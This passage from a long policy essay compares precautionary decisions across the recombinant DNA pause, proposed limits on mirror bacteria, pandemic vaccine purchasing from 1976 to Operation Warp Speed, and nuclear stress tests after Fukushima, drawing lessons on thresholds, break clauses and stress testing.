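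The pause lasted seven months, but the restrictions that followed took longer to lift. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to copy the human insulin gene travelled to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to use its high-containment rooms. The group came home with rat insulin DNA, which had contaminated the samples. That year the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin using synthetic DNA, which needed less containment. James Watson, another signatory of the letter, came to regret it. The best defence of the pause and the restrictions is that the losses were recoverable, because researchers did the delayed work within a few years. People who want a pause in AI development now routinely cite the letter as a precedent because it succeeded.

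### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but chemists can already make some of the parts.

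In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror organism unless compelling new evidence shows it to be safe. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on bacteria. Most of the scientists had at first doubted the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Governments had also supported the idea. In 2019, for example, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

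The feared harm depends on mirror bacteria finding enough food to grow. They could not digest many of the molecules that other organisms make, but ordinary *E. coli* grows well on some nutrients that are not chiral, and a mirror *E. coli* would too. Adamala and colleagues think soil, water and the insides of animals contain enough of these nutrients to support growth.

Immune systems are the next barrier, and they depend heavily on molecular shape. The body cuts an invader's proteins into short pieces and displays them, which helps it make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria constantly leak through small breaks in the skin, lungs and gut, and a healthy animal clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. They would not need to adapt to a particular host, so the same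 bacterium might infect people, livestock and crops.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria could therefore persist and spread even if they grew slowly. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, though they do not claim that this will happen. They also say that drugs or resistant crops could protect only a small part of what was at risk.

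The thirty-eight scientists who issued the warning put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., November 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. Someone would need mirror versions of all the parts of a cell and a way to assemble a living cell from parts, and nobody has either. The geneticist George Church, one of the thirty-eight, is less comfortable. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could start from published work. Noema also describes the 300-page technical report behind the warning, which found that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody objected.

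The proposed limits are narrow. Adamala and colleagues want no one to conduct or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and they suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. They recommend no new restrictions on other research into mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs, and they want most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

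### Reviews, refusals and dissent

Official bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits and noted that chemists could make the useful molecules without mirror bacteria. The following month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on red lines. In a joint statement published by NTI (2026), a US security organisation, American and Chinese non-governmental experts declared that such organisms "should never be created".

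Binding action has been slower. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at mirror life. But Ireland found no sign of a moratorium by February 2026, and the UK's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its list of topics open to misuse.

Some scientists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly and survive poorly, and he thought it too early to raise an alarm. His point about competition is plausible for soil and water, although Adamala and colleagues expect the lack of predators to partly offset this disadvantage. It applies less to infection, since the inside of a healthy animal's body has few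 bacteria to compete with.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the immune argument. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he points to animal studies in which short mirror peptides provoked strong immune responses. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality and should still work. WHO agrees about a few antibiotics but expects most to fail, and Ireland reports computer simulations that suggest the same. The evidence on immunity is thinner, because both sides are extrapolating from experiments on single molecules to a whole bacterium that nobody has seen.

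### What a safe experiment can settle

In the polyoma test, researchers built the organism people feared, kept it in a P4 laboratory and fed it to mice. If the fear had been right, the result would have been some infected mice and a reason to keep the rules. The equivalent test for mirror life would be to make a mirror bacterium and see whether it kills an animal. Even if the laboratory contained it, others could then copy the method. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

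Weakened strains offer less help here than they did in 1976. Curtiss's *E. coli* needed a chemical that is missing from the human gut, and a designer could make a mirror bacterium depend on one that is not found in nature at all. Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this dependence, and that combining several dependencies would lower the chance of escape without removing it. They also consider deliberate misuse, which Asilomar left out. A skilled person could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a weakened mirror bacterium once one existed.

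Scientists can still learn much without making a mirror bacterium. On its own, it would behave exactly like the ordinary version, so growth tests on ordinary bacteria show which nutrients it could use. An ordinary antibiotic should affect a mirror bacterium just as the mirror antibiotic affects an ordinary one, so chemists can safely test mirror antibiotics on ordinary bacteria instead. To study immunity, researchers can expose human immune cells to mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that supports such experiments, told Ireland that they should not be hard to do.

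Results of this kind could justify relaxing or tightening some limits. But researchers cannot repeat the last step of the polyoma test, because nobody can assemble a whole mirror immune system and expose it to ordinary bacteria. A regulator would eventually have to decide whether indirect evidence was enough, and a mistaken decision to relax the limits might be impossible to reverse. Keeping the ban unnecessarily would do little harm if WHO is right about the benefits, whereas a permanent ban on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s would have prevented recombinant insulin and much of modern biology.

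Monitoring is difficult for a similar reason. Kalra and colleagues doubt that rules that adapt to events would help much, because there are few reliable early signs. They want governments to start now on treaties and laws, which take years. The most likely early sign is a mirror ribosome, the large molecular machine that would build a mirror cell's proteins. But if governments waited for one before acting, they would have only the time between a ribosome and a living cell, and nobody knows how long that is. Sebastian Oehm, one of the thirty-eight, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw a line just before the final bad outcome, since crossing it even slightly puts everyone at risk.

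A ban on complete mirror genomes would block almost nothing that anyone needs, but an earlier limit, such as a ban on mirror ribosomes, would rule out what may be a cheaper way of making mirror drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one that never went into a cell. Oehm says that nobody has yet made a synthetic ribosome of either handedness that works well enough for a cell. Several groups are trying to make synthetic ribosomes for other scientific purposes, though, and he warns that research is already eroding some of the limits that regulators could set.

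## Pandemics: the wrong virus in the plan, and vaccines bought before the need

Forbidding mirror bacteria gives up little if nobody needs them, but preparing for a pandemic is expensive because a vaccine has to match the virus, takes months to make and eventually expires. A government that wants vaccine in time usually has to order it before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is. In 1976 the United States did this for a disease that never spread, and in 2009 Britain did it for one that turned out to be mild. Britain then planned for an influenza pandemic, but the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. In 2020 the United States paid for six vaccines at once without knowing whether any would work.

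### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 respiratory illness swept through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from four men, including the recruit who had died. Further tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and it resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. But doctors found no spread between people anywhere else.

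When CDC's advisers on immunisation met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano. None of them argued for a figure at the meeting. Three days later CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. No new evidence had emerged since the advisers met. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

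The advisers had also not separated the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that, if it spread, it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each chance was 10%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 1%. Neustadt and Fineberg think that asking each expert for numbers would have exposed such differences, though they found that the doctors involved disliked the idea and thought it unprofessional.

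Vaccinations began on 1 October, later than planned. Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers, which would not supply the vaccine until Congress passed a law on liability. Ten days into the campaign, three people over 70 with heart disease died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratories found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Among millions of elderly people, some will die on any given day, but health officials explained this publicly only after the deaths had made the news.

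A rarer problem, Guillain-Barré syndrome, ended the programme. The syndrome is a paralysis that usually starts in the legs and moves upwards. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a case in a patient who had recently had the vaccine, and more reports followed. CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times more likely, with a risk of about 1 in 105,000 and a 1 in 2 million risk of death. Among the more than 40 million people vaccinated, that implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Only one human case of swine flu that autumn had no direct link to pigs. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

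### Making the vaccine and giving it

Sencer's deadline came from the manufacturers, who grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs. They had just used their supply of eggs to make vaccine against another strain, and they needed a decision within about two weeks to have swine flu vaccine by the autumn. The government did not have to decide at the same time whether to vaccinate people, but Sencer's memorandum combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and surveillance in a single "go or no go" choice. Neustadt and Fineberg believe that officials could and should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it. Paul O'Neill, then the deputy budget director, remembered seeing no reason to make the president decide twice.

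Russell Alexander, an adviser from the University of Washington's public health school, had been reluctant to put foreign material into 200 million bodies without clear need. According to a New York Times reporter at the March meeting, he asked at what point in the progress of both the preparations and the disease officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody gave him an answer. Neustadt and Fineberg extended his question to any such programme, asking what evidence would make officials change course, when it would have to arrive, and what they would do instead.

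An answer would have given the programme a threshold for starting injections. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that the government could have made the vaccine and prepared the clinics, but started injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size.

CDC's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea. The vaccine takes about two weeks to produce immunity, whereas flu makes people ill within days, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country before clinics could vaccinate enough people. One official also worried about blame, and told Sencer how it would look if people died after the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator".

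The concern about speed was serious. Even in its best week, the programme vaccinated only 6.4 million people. An outbreak would have brought more people to the clinics, and sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months. A fast-moving virus might still have infected many people first, but the original plan had the same weakness, since vaccinating 213 million people in three months would have taken about 16 million injections a week.

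Stockpiling still looks like the better choice because it would have avoided the injuries. It would have saved little money, since about $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer requested was for the vaccine itself. But doses can be refrigerated until they expire, so the government could have held off on injections, which can't be undone. A risk of 1 in 105,000 would have been easy to accept in a severe pandemic but was hard to defend without one.

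Sencer and Millar, the doctor who directed the vaccination effort, defended their decision thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. That is a good argument for buying the eggs in March, but a much weaker one for injecting millions of people in November, after eight months in which the virus had not reappeared.

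The combined decision caused another difficulty in January 1977, when a different strain, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only available vaccine against it was mixed with the swine flu vaccine, whose use had been suspended. Califano had been in office for about two weeks when he had to decide whether to release the mixed vaccine. He released it after an open meeting with a wider group of advisers.

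### Dormant contracts in 2009

By 2009 several European governments had already arranged to buy pandemic vaccine. In July 2007 Britain had signed contracts with two manufacturers, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter, that would take effect when the World Health Organization declared Phase 6, the top level of its pandemic scale. Britain could then order between 30 million and 132 million doses, the larger figure being enough for two per person. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, the official review of the British response, found a real risk that Britain would have failed to secure enough vaccine without such contracts. Most governments had no such contracts, as *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* notes, while a small number of manufacturers raced to supply those that did.

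Laboratories identified a new H1N1 flu virus in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. WHO declared a pandemic (Phase 6) on 11 June, and six days later British ministers confirmed they would buy enough vaccine for the whole population. The disease proved mild for most people. By March 2010, 457 people in Britain had died of it, a small number for a pandemic, though they included previously healthy children and pregnant women.

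WHO's phases measured how far a virus had spread and ignored how ill it made people. Phase 5 required sustained spread between people in two countries of the same WHO region, and Phase 6 also required an outbreak in a second region. Tracking spread made sense for H5N1 bird flu, the virus planners had in mind. It had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections but seldom passed from one person to another, and a catastrophe was likely if it began to spread easily.

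H1N1 spread easily but rarely put anyone in hospital. The contracts came into force as written, but the event that activated them no longer meant what the planners had assumed. An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the 1976 study, examined the episode in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) and criticised the lack of any consistent measure of severity. WHO had also allowed confusion about its definition of a pandemic, because one of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff changed the wording without explanation, which led critics to suspect that WHO had quietly loosened the definition.

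Adding severity to the threshold would not have been simple. In June 2009 scientists had little confidence in their estimates of severity, and the vaccine would take four to six months to make. A government that waited for good data might have received its first doses after the winter wave. A contract could instead trigger production based on the virus's spread, then let the buyer adjust the quantity as evidence about severity arrived. Hine similarly recommended more flexible triggers, earlier measurement of severity, perhaps through blood surveys, and contracts that allow the quantity to change.

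The British contracts gave ministers plenty of choice before they placed the order but little afterwards, so they had to decide when they knew least. Their scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile of H5N1 vaccine. They also believed that each person would need two doses, and trials did not show until October 2009 that one was enough. When manufacturing yields were poor, they ordered another 30 million doses from GSK as a precaution, bringing that order to 90 million.

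Doctors in England gave about 4.88 million doses to people in the priority groups, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. The country still held just over 20 million doses when the review appeared. Like Britain, France ordered too much vaccine, and it cancelled 50 million of its 94 million doses.

### What a break clause is worth

A break clause lets a buyer cancel later deliveries, usually in return for paying the supplier's reasonable costs. Neither British contract had one in 2007. Baxter agreed to add one when Britain placed its order in 2009, and the government used it to cancel. GSK refused, but in April 2010, after negotiation, it agreed to reduce its delivery from 90 million doses to just under 35 million. Hine's team could not publish how much money clauses in both contracts would have saved, because of commercial confidentiality.

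In an invented example, a government orders 120 million doses at £5 each, delivered in six equal monthly batches, and learns after two batches that the disease is mild. Without a break clause it pays £600 million, whereas with one it pays £200 million for the doses received and perhaps £50 million towards the manufacturer's costs. If four pandemics in five turned out to be mild, the clause would save £280 million on average, so it could be worth paying a higher price to get it.

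The best time to negotiate is before a pandemic, when a manufacturer has no queue of other buyers. Companies gain from early contracts too. The UK Vaccine Industry Group's *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* credits these contracts with supporting investment in vaccine development and sparing both sides complex negotiations under pressure. A company that builds capacity for an order will want some protection if the buyer cancels, so a sensible cancellation clause has to split the loss between them.

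Hine did not blame ministers for ordering enough vaccine for everyone, and compared the purchase to insurance against a severe virus. Some of her interviewees thought that a smaller order would have been enough, with more to follow if necessary. Hine replied that this ignored the intense pressure a severe virus would have put on supply. Her defence is convincing given the contracts ministers had, because a buyer who cannot reduce an order later, and may not be able to increase it, has good reason to order a lot. Better contract terms in 2007 would have removed much of the dilemma.

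Buying vaccine also did not settle who would give it. The government negotiated with family doctors during the pandemic and agreed to pay them £5.25 a dose for the first groups of patients. It failed to reach a national deal on vaccinating young children, so local health bodies had to make their own, which some of those involved thought delayed the vaccinations. Hine recommended a "sleeping contract" with doctors, which would set the price and duties in advance and take effect when needed. The 1976 programme shows why the threshold for activating such a contract should be separate from the one for starting production.

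### Britain plans for influenza

Planning around H5N1 left Britain with too much vaccine in 2009. The consequences were worse in 2020, when the country had planned around influenza in general but faced a coronavirus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), the first report of the public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", as The National (2024) reported.

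British planners had evidence that a coronavirus could cause a serious outbreak. SARS, a coronavirus, had spread to about two dozen countries in 2003. Another, MERS, caused a large hospital outbreak in South Korea in 2015, and British officials rehearsed their response to a MERS outbreak the following year. Yet the public National Risk Register of 2017 put the possible deaths from a flu pandemic at up to 750,000 and those from any other new infectious disease at up to 100. Those figures gave departments little reason to prepare for a coronavirus that spread as widely as flu.

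NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, summarises five major flaws that the inquiry found in the country's risk assessments. These included relying too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and concentrating on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

Britain's 2007 flu plan assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from entering the country and spreading. This is reasonable for flu, which passes quickly from person to person. The plan therefore relied on treating the sick with stockpiled antiviral drugs until a vaccine arrived, and manufacturers already knew how to adapt flu vaccines to a new strain. But there was no proven drug to stockpile for a new coronavirus and no licensed human vaccine to adapt, so testing, tracing and isolation mattered much more. Britain had little capacity to do them nationally.

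The planners were right that flu was the most likely cause of a pandemic, since it had caused three in the twentieth century and another in 2009. But they chose too many measures that were useful only in a flu pandemic. Laboratories able to run large numbers of tests, trained contact tracers and a broad range of protective clothing would have helped against many diseases, but the national stockpile had been assembled for flu and held no surgical gowns.

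In 2010, Hine supported advance vaccine contracts and wanted them to be more flexible. Research Professional News' *Swine flu review in 2010 called for a wiser vaccine plan* reports that ten years later Britain was also largely unprepared to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines, and that the government was announcing a further £215 million for vaccine development and the factories the country lacked.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended, among other things, a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years and a single independent body responsible for preparedness. Exercises help only if they vary the disease, because rehearsing only flu outbreaks mainly prepares a country for flu.

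### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up the development of a Covid-19 vaccine. Officials already knew the disease was severe, so they were much less uncertain than their predecessors in 1976 about whether a vaccine was needed. They did not know which vaccine would work, so the programme selected candidates that provoke immunity in different ways, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's auditors.

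Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates of three types. Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson put similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK supplied the protein itself. Slaoui and Hepburn, two of the programme's leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that having two candidates of each type would protect the programme if one failed or had manufacturing problems.

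Mixing vaccine types is valuable because similar vaccines tend to fail together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each type has a 50% chance of being suitable for the virus, independently of the others, and a candidate of a suitable type has a 60% chance of success.

| Candidates funded | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Six of the same type | 50% |
| Two of each of three types | 80% |

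Five extra candidates of the same type add only 20 percentage points, because all six fail if the type is unsuitable. Spreading six candidates over three types adds 50 points. The calculation would be less encouraging for a virus such as HIV, because every type of vaccine researchers have tried against it has failed.

The government also paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, taking on much of the loss if a candidate failed. A company spending its own money would normally wait for the results before making large quantities, since a failed vaccine is worthless, but waiting would have added months. Because companies produced doses during the trials, they had them ready when regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020.

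The contracts divided the risk differently. Moderna received about $955 million for development and a separate order worth about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development, and its $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses was payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Spending on developing, making and buying vaccines eventually passed $30 billion, according to a draft government audit reported by Rappler. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the government had bought 1.2 billion doses by 1 April 2021, which is more than three for every American.

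The two mRNA vaccines came first, although no regulator had licensed one before 2020. Johnson & Johnson's viral-vector vaccine followed in February 2021. American regulators authorised Novavax's protein vaccine only in July 2022, and never authorised AstraZeneca's or the Sanofi and GSK vaccine. A planner who picked the type with the best record in 2020 would probably have chosen protein vaccines, the slowest of the three types to arrive.

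Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* that capacity to make three billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. Capacity for another billion courses would be worth $576 to $989 a course, because the most urgent needs would already have been met. Pfizer's first American contract set a price of $39 for a two-dose course. The estimates measure the value of fast supply worldwide, not how much Warp Speed added, since some companies would have produced vaccines without it, though probably more slowly. Even so, $576 is nearly 15 times $39, so the value could be far lower than estimated and still exceed the price.

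*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a buyer who wants speed should pay for factories directly and accept most of the risk of failure. A promise to buy successful doses gives a company too little reason to build as much capacity as society needs, because most of the benefit of ending a pandemic early goes to people other than its shareholders.

Warp Speed also bought far more doses than Americans used, and the government later gave hundreds of millions of them to other countries. It ordered more doses per person than Britain did in 2009, but few people call its orders a fiasco, because the disease was severe. Judging either purchase fairly requires considering what the buyers could have known when they signed and whether the contract let them change the order at little cost.

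### Paying for factories between pandemics

Since 2020, governments have tried to reserve vaccine manufacturing capacity so that they do not have to choose a product before they know the virus. Under its EU FAB scheme, the European Commission signed contracts with several manufacturers in June 2023 to reserve capacity for up to 325 million doses a year. The companies keep production lines for mRNA, protein and virus-based vaccines ready in return for an annual fee. The budget was about €160 million a year, or roughly 50 cents for each dose of capacity, excluding the cost of the vaccine itself. Over eight years, the fees could reach nearly €1.3 billion even if no doses are produced.

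Britain chose a vaccine factory that stays in use between pandemics. Under a ten-year partnership agreed in 2022, Moderna built a plant at Harwell in Oxfordshire, which opened in 2025. It can make up to 100 million doses a year in normal times and up to 250 million in a pandemic. Routine orders keep the staff in practice and cover part of the cost. But the arrangement makes Britain depend heavily on one company and one type of vaccine.

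Manufacturers held in reserve for a pandemic need practice. Emergent BioSolutions had a US federal contract dating from 2012 to keep manufacturing capacity ready, and the government called on it in 2020. In early 2021, ingredients from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's at the company's Baltimore plant, and regulators stopped production. Congressional investigators found in 2022 that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had gone to waste. The government had reserved a building and equipment, but the company could not reliably make both vaccines at the scale required.

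The United States has since cut back on mRNA vaccine development. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against H5N1 bird flu, which was spreading in American dairy cattle. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that such vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. He wanted to move the money to what he called safer, broader vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, gave a different reason in the *Washington Post*, writing that mRNA vaccines had failed to earn the public's trust.

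Many vaccine scientists objected that mRNA vaccines are the fastest to redesign. In 2020 Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. mRNA vaccines are also made without hens' eggs, which matters if the threat is a disease of birds.

A pandemic vaccine mainly has to keep people alive during the first waves, and the mRNA vaccines did this well in 2021. Kennedy was right, though, that protection against infection fades within months and that new variants can evade it. Bhattacharya's point is stronger, because a vaccine protects few people if most refuse it. That is a reason to have other types of vaccine available, and what officials say about a vaccine can affect public trust in it.

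The cancellations also narrowed the American portfolio. In May 2025 the health department had announced a $500 million programme to develop broad vaccines from whole inactivated viruses, an older method. The programme may succeed, but a government that puts most of its money into one approach, whether this one or mRNA, has little to fall back on if that approach fails.

By cancelling the Moderna contract, the government gave up a right to buy pandemic flu vaccine as well as a research project. In December 2025 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to pay up to $54.3 million towards the bird flu vaccine's final-stage trial, which Moderna planned to start in early 2026. In return, Moderna promised that in a pandemic it would reserve 20% of its manufacturing capacity for that vaccine to supply low- and middle-income countries.

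## Nuclear plants and banks: stress tests that set likelihood aside

A spare generator is useful whatever causes a blackout, so planners can sometimes set aside the cause and use a stress test to find out what fails once the power is gone, in what order, and with how much margin. American bank supervisors used stress tests in 2009, during the financial crisis, and European nuclear regulators used them after the Fukushima accident of 2011. An EU feasibility study, *Stress tests & Critical Infrastructure* (2014), looked at both as possible models for other infrastructure. British MPs now want stress tests for AI in finance.

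### What a risk estimate can miss

A risk estimate for a reactor multiplies the chances of a series of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its grid connection once in 20 years, that all its backup diesel generators then fail one time in 1,000, and that in one of ten such cases engineers fail to restore power before the fuel overheats. The estimate is one meltdown in 200,000 years, but it assumes that the failures are independent. If, every 1,000 years on average, a flood disables both the grid connection and the diesels and stops the repair crews, the real risk is about 200 times higher.

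On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The European Commission concluded in *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) that reactors need protection even against accidents that experts consider highly improbable.

A stress test of Fukushima would have assumed that the plant had already lost grid power and its diesel generators, and estimated how many hours the operators had before the fuel was damaged. That estimate does not require knowing the chance of a tsunami. However, it does not show how much the protection is worth. A regulator who can afford only one new bunker when two plants need one still has to judge which plant is more likely to lose power.

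### Europe's reactors without power

Two weeks after the tsunami, EU leaders asked for stress tests of every nuclear plant in the Union. Operators examined their own plants by the end of October 2011, national regulators checked the results by the end of December, and foreign experts then reviewed the regulators' reports. The tests were voluntary, but they covered all 132 reactors then operating in the EU, and Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

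FANC's *“Belgian Stress tests” specifications* (2011), the Belgian regulator's version of the instructions, required operators to assume that their defences failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". Operators first assumed the loss of the grid, then of the ordinary backup generators, then of any other backup power. They also assumed the loss of the river or sea water that normally cools the plant, and finally the loss of power and cooling water together. They had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours. If one event could plausibly damage every reactor on a site, they had to assume that it did.

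At each step the operators looked for cliff edges, points where a slightly worse event causes a much worse outcome. A flood just below the top of a dike may do no damage, while one slightly higher can submerge the generators. Batteries also have a cliff edge, because the instruments and valves they power work until the charge runs out. The operators then calculated the coping time, which is how long staff would have to act before the plant reached the edge.

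European regulators work together through a body called ENSREG. Its *Peer review report* (2012) lists how long a plant can typically cope after losing its grid connection and backup generators if staff take no countermeasures.

| What is at risk | Time before trouble starts |
|---|---|
| Core of some boiling water reactors | 30–40 minutes |
| Core of a large pressurised water reactor | 1–4 hours |
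| Core of a small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| Spent fuel pool, in the worst case | 7–9 hours |
| Batteries, as designed | 1–3 hours |

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the shortest times applied to Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden, whose core cooling relied on electric pumps. Most of these figures are conservative. In tests at some plants, for instance, batteries lasted six to nine hours. Countermeasures can also extend the times considerably. At many plants, diesel-driven pumps that feed water to the steam generators would raise them to more than 72 hours.

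Following the failures in order also exposed weaknesses that had little to do with the size of the disaster. Some valves close automatically when the power fails, which is normally safe but could block the water needed for emergency cooling. Electric turnstiles might lock staff out of rooms where they would need to open valves by hand. Some sites had enough people and equipment to handle one damaged reactor but not several at once.

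For the peer review, more than 70 experts from 24 countries sent the national regulators over 2,000 written questions, met for two weeks in Luxembourg, and visited every participating country. Each regulator could comment on the report about its country, but the visiting team had the final say. Some operators had left out cliff edges, and the reviewers obtained the missing figures.

National regulators found no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly every plant needed improvements. According to the European Commission, staff at four reactors would have had less than an hour to restore power or cooling, and ten reactors had no instruments on site to detect earthquakes. In many cases, operators had still not carried out measures agreed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The Commission estimated that upgrades would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

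### What the European tests left out

Even people who had agreed to set likelihood aside found it difficult. The instructions required operators to raise the assumed flood level in steps until something failed. ENSREG found that only a few countries did this. Many others argued that a flood higher than the plant's design allowed for was too rare to examine, although the tests were meant to suspend that reasoning. The British regulator, ONR, similarly reported in *Stress tests* (2011) that operators had concentrated on showing that they met existing standards and had not calculated in detail how far beyond those standards their plants would hold out.

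Someone also has to choose which disasters a stress test assumes. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests ignored ageing and design faults. Its general point gained support in the summer of 2012, when inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the steel of the pressure vessel at Doel 3, a Belgian reactor that had just been through the tests. A test that starts with a loss of power and assumes a sound vessel will not find such flaws.

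The EU stress tests also left out terrorism, although Belgium added it to its own tests. A separate EU group dealt with security, but it reviewed general methods rather than individual plants. The stress test results are still relevant to terrorism, because a plant that can cope without power or cooling water can do so whatever caused the loss. But an attacker can also deliberately damage the backup equipment, whereas a flood would damage it only by chance.

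Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) criticized the tests for having no pass mark and suggested that their designers had not wanted any plant to fail. A pass mark would have made countries easier to compare, but it would also have given operators a reason to hide cliff edges, which foreign reviewers would have struggled to find without the operators' help. Leaving it out was probably right for a first search for weak points, provided that regulators then made operators fix them.

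The repairs took much longer than planned. The Commission wanted most of them finished by 2015. In France, the regulator, ASN, ordered the power company EDF to install a heavily protected diesel generator at every reactor by the end of 2018, but ASN reports that EDF could not meet the deadline for 54 reactors. EDF says in its *Universal Registration Document 2020* that it put a temporary generator at each of its 58 reactors in 2013. More of the French work has become part of the ten-yearly safety reviews, and ASN's successor, ASNR, scheduled modifications to the 1,300-megawatt reactors from early 2026. Some countries have yet to finish their post-Fukushima repairs, according to the European Commission's *Nuclear safety* page.

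### FLEX: portable pumps and a vote about floods

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every nuclear plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. The industry's response is called FLEX. In the first hours, a plant relies on its batteries and on pumps driven by the reactor's steam. Staff then connect portable generators, pumps and hoses stored on the site. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send larger equipment within about a day. Each site keeps one more set of the main portable equipment than it has reactors, so a site with two reactors has three sets.

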